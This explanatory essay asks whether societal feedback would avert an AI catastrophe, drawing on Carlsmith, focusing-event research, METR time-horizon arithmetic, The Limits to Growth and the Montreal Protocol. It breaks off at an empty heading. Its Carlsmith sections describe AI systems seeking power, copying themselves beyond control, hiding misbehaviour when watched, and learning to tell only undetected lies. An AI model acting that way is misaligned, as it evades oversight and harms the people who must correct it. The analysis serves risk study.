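# Would governments and markets stop an AI catastrophe in time?

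## The argument that society would react, and what a reaction must achieve

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning very large or irreversible harm, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future. They usually argue this by describing a catastrophe pathway, a sequence of events that leads from today's AI systems to that harm. For example, companies build more capable systems, the systems take over more work and more decisions, something goes wrong, and people try to undo it only when it is too late. In many of these accounts, governments, markets, companies and the public do little in response. Critics argue that this is unrealistic because real societies react to danger. They say that regulators ban things, investors sell, customers leave and voters get angry, and that many disasters that experts predicted never happened. Those who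 fear a catastrophe answer that a reaction may come too late, fix the wrong thing, or fail because companies and countries keep racing each other.

Corrective feedback is a reaction to a growing danger, by governments, markets, companies or the public, that reduces the danger. Hardly anyone denies that there would be some, but people disagree about how much there would be, how soon it would come, and whether it would address the right problem.

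### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert, a Swedish philosopher, made the critics' argument in a 2016 post. He argued that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how far others will go to avoid them, a tendency he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Later writers predicted that societies would exhaust their resources or wreck their environment, and others feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Schubert thought that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but determined and inventive people prevented it.

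He suggested two causes. Forecasters extend trend lines because that is much easier than working out how people will respond once they see where the trend is going. They also mix predictions with warnings. Someone who wants action has a reason to announce that disaster is coming, since "disaster will come if nobody acts" sounds weak when everyone knows that somebody will act.

Schubert offered sleepwalk bias as one reason to think forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic. He did not say that societies never sleepwalk, and he allowed that stronger reasons might point the other way, so that people are on balance too optimistic about the risk of human extinction. He also thought that people who study such risks professionally might already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He warned that if everyone expects others to deal with the problem, fewer people will deal with it, and the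 optimistic forecast will fail because, like the pessimistic one, it left out how people would react.

The evidence that forecasters as a group lean towards gloom is fairly weak. Schubert listed examples, but counterexamples are easy to find. Many people foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, and their warnings prevented neither. To establish the bias, somebody would have to collect a representative sample of warnings, including forgotten ones, and check how each turned out. Even that sample would omit disasters that kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record them.

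In an addition to the post, Schubert wrote that sleepwalking is more likely with some dangers than with others, depending on whether people can see the disaster coming in time and whether they can then do anything about it. These differences matter more for AI than the average likelihood of sleepwalking does. He guessed that forecasters allow too little for them. If so, any argument from history depends heavily on the choice of reference class (the set of past cases with which one compares a new case), and a good record against slow and visible dangers is weak evidence about a fast or hidden one.

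### Warnings that look wrong once people heed them

Suppose an engineer tells a town that the river will flood it next spring, and the town raises its dike and stays dry. Whether the engineer was wrong depends on what she meant. If she meant a conditional forecast, which describes what will happen if nobody changes course, she was not shown to be wrong, because the town did change course. If she meant an all-things-considered forecast, which includes people's likely reactions, she was wrong because she didn't account for the town raising its dike. The two forecasts can use the same words, so someone who looks back years later and sees that no flood came may not be able to tell which one she made.

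The long record of failed prophecies of doom includes both false alarms and warnings that led people to prevent the disaster. Critics of AI forecasts can fairly cite the successful warnings as proof that societies respond, but not as proof that the danger was imaginary or that the response would have come without the warning.

A self-defeating prediction is one that becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that takes up Schubert's idea, uses this to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular press than in their papers. If they forecast the warming that will occur after worried governments cut emissions, they may remove the worry that produces the cuts. The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead, with one probability of disaster if nobody responds and another if people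 respond in a specified way. It also suggests that the enormous disagreement over AI risk comes partly from people assuming different responses without saying so.

A reader of the essay objected that a forecast can normally still be accurate if it takes into account how people will react to it, and this can be shown mathematically. Let *p* be the probability of disaster that a forecaster announces, and *f(p)* the probability once people have heard it. The forecast is accurate when *f(p)* = *p*. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the outcome, at least one such *p* must exist between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60% when the forecaster announces no danger at all and falls in a straight line to 10% when she announces certain doom, so that *f(p)* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If she announces 60%, the chance drops to 30% and she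 looks like an alarmist. If she announces 10%, the chance is 55% and she looks complacent. Only an announcement of 40% is accurate. To find that number, she has to know how strongly people respond to warnings, and nobody knows that for AI. Even though people in this example respond strongly, the chance of disaster is still 40% when the forecast is accurate.

### Correction in Carlsmith's account

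Some arguments for AI risk account for society's reaction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for danger into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The fourth is that some AI systems will seek power in ways their makers did not intend and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. People could keep the fourth from leading to the fifth by noticing what a system is doing and stopping it, which Carlsmith calls correction. Correction is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory finds that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

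One correction can lead to others. Carlsmith expects that after a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures pass laws, states sign agreements and engineers change their standards. A frightening enough failure could also make previously unthinkable measures possible. He points to the decline of nuclear power after well-known accidents and the general refusal to clone humans as signs that societies can give up a technology they had reasons to pursue. He thinks such feedback could well be enough to avert catastrophe. In 2021 he estimated the overall risk by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

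Much of the hope rests on warning shots, events that reveal a danger while there is still time to prevent the worst of it. Carlsmith expects some, because weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, and he would rather have them early. But he calls it overoptimistic to rely on them, even if capabilities grow slowly. People may recognise a problem and not know how to solve it. They may also apply a remedy that hides it. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies nobody detects. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying fault remains, and the decline will look like success. Some developers may also understand the risk and go ahead anyway, for profit or for fear of a rival, which puts pressure on the careful ones. Making systems safe takes money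 and reduces performance, which Carlsmith calls an alignment tax, and without coordination the developers who accept this burden fall behind.

He compares AI risk with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest level in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He grants that harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to its source, both of which would help. Still, climate change shows that a clear warning and a few decades are not always enough.

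### Focusing events

Political scientists have long studied how shocks change policy. In 1984, John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later gave the term a definition that researchers could test. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

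Some dangers from AI fit this definition much better than others. An attack by AI agents on a specific company, such as the one on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, has a date and a victim. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines has neither, and there is no single day when everyone learns of it.

Focusing events have mixed effects. Birkland's *After Disaster* examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. Changing policy is harder. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings attract intense attention and seldom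 produce new policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters fail to mobilise people, and that a single event rarely opens the way for change because experience of the problem has to accumulate. They also warn that a new law does not prove anyone has learned something, since many laws passed after a disaster just send more money to existing programmes.

Some people who worry about AI think a warning shot must do far more than attract attention. Under one definition, it is convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. Hardly any focusing event in any field has turned a majority of policymakers against a whole industry. The definition suits people who believe that only a halt would prevent a catastrophe. If smaller measures such as security rules or limits on particular uses can remove the danger, an event that falls well short of the definition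 may still be enough. Even an event that meets the definition may not be enough, because a majority that wants to stop AI development may have no means of doing so.

### Five steps from warning to correction

For a warning to lead to a correction that prevents the catastrophe, five things have to happen.

1. Somebody notices the danger. A system that behaves well whenever it expects observation makes this difficult.
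2. People attribute it to AI. Investigators could read the logs of an AI agent that broke into a computer network. If someone designed a virus with the help of AI, they might never find out.
3. Those with power find it worth acting on. They may instead regard the harm as a fair price for the benefits, or take an AI-driven cyberattack as a reason to buy more AI for defence.
4. They adopt a measure that works. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that this takes preparation: governments need the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, which the two call an "Off Switch", before the political will to use it arrives. Both authors favour an eventual halt, but the point about preparation holds for milder measures too.
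5. The measure takes effect before the point of no return, the moment after which no available action can prevent the catastrophe. People may pass that moment without knowing it.

A string of likely steps can make an unlikely whole. Give each step a chance of 0.8, on condition that the earlier ones have succeeded. Then one warning leads to a successful correction with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. More warnings help a good deal. If three come and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, about 70%. The result is very sensitive to the figure one starts from, and no data fix that figure for AI:

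| Chance of each step | One warning succeeds | At least one of three independent warnings succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 93% |

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the three warnings are independent. The same governments, companies and rivalries would shape the response to each, so whatever blocks a response to the first will probably still be there for the second. If a workable measure exists either for all three warnings or for none, again with a chance of 0.8, the 70% falls to 64%. If the willingness to act is also common to all three, it falls to 57%. If all five steps have the same outcome for every warning, three warnings are no better than one, and the figure returns to 33%. Dependence can also help because, according to DeLeo and colleagues, experience accumulates, so a second incident may lead to a successful response because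 of the first. But people may instead get used to incidents, and nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI.

Carlsmith, who multiplies probabilities in his own argument, lists some hazards of the method that apply here. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they set the later chances too low. For example, they may judge a government that has already blamed AI for a disaster and decided to act as if it were an ordinary government. The total also depends on how many steps the process is divided into, because people hesitate to give any step a chance near 1. A catastrophe might also be avoided for reasons outside the chain, for instance because the technical problem turns out to be easy. The 33% illustrates how five fairly good chances combine and is not an estimate.

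### How much can change during the delay

The fifth step is a matter of speed, and here the arithmetic is simple. Call the time between the first clear sign of a danger and a measure that reduces it the response lag, *L*. If some quantity doubles every *T* months, then during the lag it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

Over a 24-month lag, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. A two-year delay is not unusual for legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and in that time the faster quantity would grow about 19-fold and the slower one about fivefold. Because the growth is exponential, halving the lag to 12 months would reduce the faster quantity's growth from 64-fold to eightfold.

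If the quantity can grow by a factor *M* between the first clear sign and the point of no return, the time available is *T* × log₂ *M*, where *T* is the doubling time. For a 16-fold margin, that is 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower. A legislature that needs between 16 and 28 months to act would therefore be in time only at the slower rate.

The two doubling times come from measurements of AI task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, originally estimated that this length doubled about every seven months. Progress has been quicker since 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*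 (2026) gives a figure of four months. The doubling time seems to be better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A change of up to 10% in the doubling time would still put the 64 anywhere from about 44 to about 100.

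The formula also assumes that *T* is constant, but AI may be shortening it by speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that train the most capable models of their time). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. For example, if the doubling time were four months in the first year of a two-year lag and two months in the second, the growth would be 512-fold.

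None of these figures measures danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, while most work is messier. METR also considers its own values above 16 hours unreliable. Newsroom America reports that in a later set of tests that called for more judgment, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real research work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, even the seven-month rate may be too fast for real work, and the four-month rate would be further off.

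Equal multiples of task length can also represent unequal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Danger may rise even less evenly, staying low through several doublings of task length and then jumping when a system becomes able to copy itself out of its developer's control.

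The danger to people comes from the gap between what AI systems can do and what defences can stop, and defences improve too. Carlsmith expects a future world to be much better at detecting and containing misbehaving AI, partly with the help of other AI. If capabilities double every four months and defences every six, then over a 24-month lag capabilities grow 64-fold and defences 16-fold, so the gap, measured as a ratio, grows only fourfold.

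## The Limits to Growth: a forecast of collapse criticised for leaving out prices

People argued about whether forecasters leave out society's reactions long before many worried about AI. The fullest early dispute was about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, industrialists and officials. In their computer model, World3, population and industry grew until sometime in the twenty-first century and then collapsed. Economists objected that the people in the model kept using up resources without reacting to scarcity. Both sides wrote their assumptions as equations, so anyone can add the missing reaction and see how much the forecast changes.

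### How World3 reached a collapse

World3 followed five quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drove growth. A larger population had more children, and more factories could produce more equipment for new factories. Other loops limited growth. If population outgrew the food supply, food per person fell and more people died. Pollution shortened lives and reduced harvests. Industry used up metals and fuels, and as the best deposits ran out, it took more capital to extract the same amount.

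Many of these effects came with a delay. For example, the team calculated the effect of phasing out the pesticide DDT worldwide between 1970 and 2000. The amount of DDT in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not fall back to its 1970 level until 1995.

For the "standard run", the team assumed that people's values and the economy would stay much as they had been for the past hundred years. They gave the world enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In the run, industry grows until it needs enormous amounts of material. Extraction takes more and more capital, which leaves less for new factories, and eventually investment cannot even replace the machines that wear out. Industry shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on it for fertiliser, fuel and equipment fail too. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die from lack of food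 and medical care.

A supply for 250 years sounds ample, but it runs out much sooner if use keeps growing. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use and use grows at a rate *r* per year, the stock lasts

ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years.

Known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last only 154. A supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts about 60 years if use grows by 4% a year.

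The team said that the exact dates in the run meant nothing. But they also said that without major change, growth would certainly stop within a century, which is a rather confident conditional forecast.

### What happens to copper when its price can rise

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, became the best-known critic. Nordhaus (1973), in *World dynamics*, attacked World2, an earlier and simpler model by Jay Forrester, whose methods the World3 team used. In an interview printed in the journalist Willem Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), he complained that when resources run out in Forrester's model, "Prices don't go up; people don't get upset; firms don't try to economize". The model also had no political system, so it left out any government response where prices failed.

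If demand for copper outruns what existing mines can supply, buyers bid against each other and the price rises. Cable makers use thinner wire, and scrap dealers start stripping old buildings. Power companies switch to aluminium lines, plumbers to plastic pipe and telephone companies to glass fibre. Ore that was too poor to mine at the old price becomes profitable, so companies open new mines, look for more deposits and develop cheaper ways to treat low-grade rock. Use falls, supply grows, and the price stops rising or comes down again. None of these people has to foresee a shortage or care about one, as long as they respond to the price.

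In 1970, the world's known copper reserves were 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the rate of use at the time, or 21 years if use kept growing at 4.6% a year. Mines have since produced roughly twice those reserves, and in 2024 the US Geological Survey put the remaining reserves at about a billion tonnes. Reserves are only the metal that companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when people search harder or mine more cheaply. Use also grew about half as fast as *The Limits to Growth* projected in 1972, partly because people reacted to prices and partly because economic growth slowed after 1973.

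Markets take time to react to higher prices, because a new mine can take more than a decade to open and people do not replace their cars and furnaces as soon as fuel becomes expensive. In December 1973, Nordhaus (1973) wrote that if the Limits scenario was plausible, shortages would probably appear first in energy. Oil prices were about to quadruple, though this was because producers cut supply, not because wells ran dry. Nordhaus (1980) later found that energy demand barely responded to price in the short run.

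Economists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. To cut use by 10%, the price must rise by a factor of (1/0.9)^(1/*e*), where *e* is the elasticity. If *e* is 0.1 in the first year and 0.5 after ten years of adapting, the price must nearly triple to achieve that cut in the first year, but a 23% rise is enough after ten. These illustrative figures show how a society can adapt to scarcity in the long run and still suffer badly in the meantime. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, writing after the oil shock, found the price mechanism "less than dependable".

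### How strong the reaction has to be

Twenty years after the first report, three of its authors published an update with much the same model, and Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, worked out how much technical progress would reverse the result. He used a simple economy in which labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 20%, and land and natural resources for 10% each. Population grows by 1% a year, the amount of land is fixed, and the use of resources shrinks by 0.5% a year as they run down. If technology improves at a rate *h*, income per person grows at

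*g* = (*h* − 0.0025)/0.8.

In the model, income per person falls by about 0.3% a year if there is no technical progress. It rises if the rate of technical progress, *h*, exceeds 0.25%, and grows by about 0.9% a year if *h* is 1%. Nordhaus put the historical rate in developed countries at 1% to 2%. Whether the model ends in decline or growth therefore depends on whether it includes a fairly small amount of technical progress each year.

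Researchers at the University of Sussex had reached a similar conclusion in 1973. Cole, Freeman and colleagues examined the world models sector by sector in *Thinking about the future* (known in the United States as *Models of Doom*), which includes Freeman's chapter "Malthus with a computer". They found that steady improvements of one or two per cent a year in finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

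But Nordhaus's calculation assumes that people can replace scarce resources with labour and capital indefinitely, and this assumption is as important as the one he criticised. If production needs some minimum amount of a resource and nothing can replace it, output must eventually shrink along with the supply. As Nordhaus put it, a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He concluded that only evidence about how easily people can substitute one thing for another and how fast technology improves could settle the matter.

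Nordhaus's evidence mostly favoured the economists. Relative to American wages, the prices of oil and coal fell by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970, and those of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6% to 2.4% a year over about a century. Timber, however, became more expensive. For most resources the decline stopped around 1970, but Nordhaus did not find a general turn towards scarcity.

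### What the modellers had included

Some of the criticism fitted World2 better than World3. Nordhaus complained that population in the models grew faster as people became richer, when in reality it grows more slowly. But in World3, people want fewer children as industry grows, after a delay of a generation or two. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) disputed the complaint even for World2, replying in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship in the model with data that reflected several influences at once. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the modellers, retells this exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and concludes that Nordhaus had misunderstood the method.

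The team also built a separate model of a resource like chromium that included prices. As good ore runs out in this model, the price rises, and people use the metal more efficiently and switch to others. This made the metal last 125 years instead of 95, and doubling the reserves added only another 20. World3 itself had no market price. Extraction took more capital as resources ran down, which left less for the rest of the economy, but this did not set off the full range of saving, substitution and invention that economists expect.

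Later runs added technology and policy, and most of them still ended in collapse:

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three quarters | Pollution |
| Constant population after 1975 | Exhaustion of resources |

*The Limits to Growth* warns that industrial growth alone can use up resources. The model settled into a steady state if people held population constant from 1975, stopped the growth of industrial capital by 1990 and adopted cleaner and more efficient technology. When the team delayed those policies until 2000, the steady state no longer lasted. The model therefore allowed for a successful reaction, but the modellers had to put it in by hand, since worsening conditions did not lead anyone in the model to act.

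Nordhaus rightly objected that these tests proved little, because none of them included continuing technical progress. When growth is exponential, a single doubling of resources delays collapse by a few years, while an improvement that repeats every year can keep pace with the growth.

The modellers' better reply was about pollution. A copper shortage makes copper more expensive for the people who use it, but a factory can foul a river without paying for the harm to people downstream. The price of its products doesn't rise, so its customers have no reason to buy less. Nordhaus agreed, telling Oltmans that prices could not be expected to provide clean air and water. By 1992 he thought that limits to growth were more likely to come from pollution, or from a lack of political will to control it, than from shortages of raw materials.

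Nordhaus illustrated the danger with carbon dioxide. In his example, a catastrophe would follow if the air held 600 billion tons more carbon than before industrialization, and natural processes remove 1/120 of the excess each year, or 5 billion tons at that threshold. If two thirds of emissions stay in the air, the world can emit at most 7.5 billion tons a year without eventually crossing the threshold, about a quarter more than it was emitting in 1992. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. If they were, cheap copper would not prevent the catastrophe, and emissions would have no price until a government set one.

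### The Lucas critique

In 1976, Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a general version of the complaint that models leave out how people adapt. Governments were planning economic policy with models whose equations described how people had behaved under past policies. Lucas pointed out that people choose their behaviour partly according to the policy they expect, so if the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and the old equations give misleading results.

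The usual example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have tried to create more jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and most of the extra jobs disappear. The old relationship held only while people didn't expect anyone to exploit it.

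Lucas's argument applies to parts of World3, though he was not writing about it. The team based its link between wealth and resource use partly on how Americans had consumed steel and copper as they grew richer. Metals were getting cheaper relative to wages for most of that time, so a curve drawn from it is a poor guide to what people do when metals become scarce.

The critique doesn't show that the real outcome would be better than the model predicts, because people's reactions can also make a shortage worse. Many drivers in the 1970s expected a petrol shortage and worsened it by filling their tanks at once. The critique also applies to optimistic forecasts. Nordhaus's rate of technical progress comes from a period when resource prices were mostly falling, and it might not stay the same under severe scarcity.

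### A bet on five metals

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted mass famine, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay them the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more ten years later, after adjustment for inflation, and they would pay him the difference if it cost less.

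The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win depended partly on the decade, though many people took it as proof that he was right about scarcity in general. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists later calculated the outcome of the same wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of them. Nordhaus's figures also suggest that the 1980s were unusual. Nearly all the resources he studied became cheaper relative to wages in that decade, and he warned against giving it much weight because of the strong influence of the business cycle. Over ten years, metal prices depend on recessions and on events such as the collapse of the international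 tin cartel in 1985, as well as on how much metal is left.

Simon's win is still evidence against the idea that a growing population must soon make metals more expensive, but it isn't evidence about pollution. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare.

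### Comparing the runs with what happened

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared World3 with 30 years of data in 2008 and with 40 years in 2012. According to Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, the standard run fitted best both times. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios from a 2005 version of the model. In the two scenarios that fitted best, growth stopped within about a decade, but only one ended in collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst.

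These results support a collapse less strongly than they seem to. Herrington found that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant. The scenarios have similar periods of growth and differ mainly in what follows, so data from the growth period can do little to distinguish them. A model without any collapse could fit the same decades equally well.

In the main run of the 1992 update, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, and industrial production per person peaks around 2010. Worldwide, both have instead kept rising. The modellers can answer that they never claimed to get the timing right. In that case a missed date doesn't refute the model, but a good match with past growth is also little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

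### When a missing reaction ruins a scenario

Leaving out prices seriously weakened the standard run, because its collapse came from a shortage of things that people buy and sell. A rising copper price gives the people who use copper a reason to use less and rewards anyone who finds more. Nordhaus's threshold of 0.25% suggests that this reaction didn't have to be strong, as long as it continued and substitutes existed.

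Leaving out prices matters much less in the runs where pollution causes the collapse, because polluting doesn't become more expensive unless a government steps in. To dismiss those runs, a critic would have to show that governments would notice the harm and act before delays in the system made it too late, rather than just observe that societies adapt.

A critic of an AI scenario has to do the same work. The price argument is stronger against a story of economic crisis, such as the Citrini scenario for 2028, than against one in which an AI company endangers people who are neither its customers nor its investors. The company may profit right up to the disaster, in which case something other than the price of its product would have to prompt any reaction.

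## Ozone depletion and the year 2000 problem: two dangers that were corrected

Market prices did nothing to limit pollution from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because people who bought products made with these gases, such as refrigerators, hairspray and plastic foam, did not pay for the damage to the ozone layer. Governments still ended nearly all production before the worst of the harm occurred. In the year 2000 problem, programmers around the world corrected date errors in computers before a fixed deadline. People who expect society to deal with AI in time can cite both cases, though it is much less clear how large the danger was in the year 2000 problem.

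### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so less ozone means more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer harvests.

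Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but the first reactions came within a year. Oregon passed a law against CFC spray cans in 1975, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its sprays. Many Americans gave up spray cans before any law required it. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans were the easiest to give up because other propellants were available and often cheaper. Manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators and foams and as solvents, and by the mid-1980s growth in these uses had offset most of the reduction.

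In the early 1980s, the danger from CFCs seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

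Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then cut that use in half by the end of the 1990s. These limits would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, so the protection came mostly from later revisions. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries switch. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, notes that the protocol is one of the few treaties every country has ratified. A 2016 amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, replacement gases that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

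| Step | Date | Years after the 1974 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon passes its law on CFC sprays | 1975 | 1 |
| The US bans most CFC sprays | 1978 | 4 |
| Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | 1985 | 11 |
| Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 |
| The first limits under the treaty take effect | 1989 | 15 |
| Developed countries end nearly all CFC production | 1996 | 22 |
| Ozone-depleting substances peak in the atmosphere | about 2000 | 26 |
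| Developing countries reach their deadline for CFCs | 2010 | 36 |
| Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level (2022 forecast) | about 2066 | 92 |

How long governments took to respond depends on what counts as the first clear sign of danger. Counting from the 1974 paper, a national ban on one use of CFCs took four years and a treaty took 13. The treaty came only 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, but that speed depended on the 11 years before the discovery, when chemists worked out the theory and diplomats began negotiating. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole, while researchers were still flying aircraft through it to find out.

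### What made the ban possible

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1975 the company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It then disputed the evidence for a decade, and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it began to support international limits, but in early March 1988 it was still telling US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, after a panel organised by NASA had found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

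The evidence had become stronger, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a ban, which James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise in *There's money in the air* (1997). CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and many competitors could make them. The substitutes were harder to make and sold at higher prices, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. A worldwide ban would create a market for the substitutes and stop foreign rivals from undercutting DuPont. The case shows that a large company can change sides when it has something else to sell, but not that evidence of harm is enough to make a company give up its main business.

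The US government had strong reasons to act too. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted.

Countries that expected smaller benefits might have stayed out and gone on making CFCs, so the treaty restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later restrict trade in products that contained the gases. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules made membership attractive once enough countries had joined. If a country saves an amount *s* by staying out and loses an amount *t* in trade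 for each member of the treaty, it does better by joining once the number of members exceeds *s*/*t*. Cheap substitutes kept *s* low, which reduced the number of members needed.

Few people expected all this to work. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who studied the ozone layer, had doubted that the treaty would work as well as it did. "I was pretty naive about the politics", he said, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

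### The world avoided

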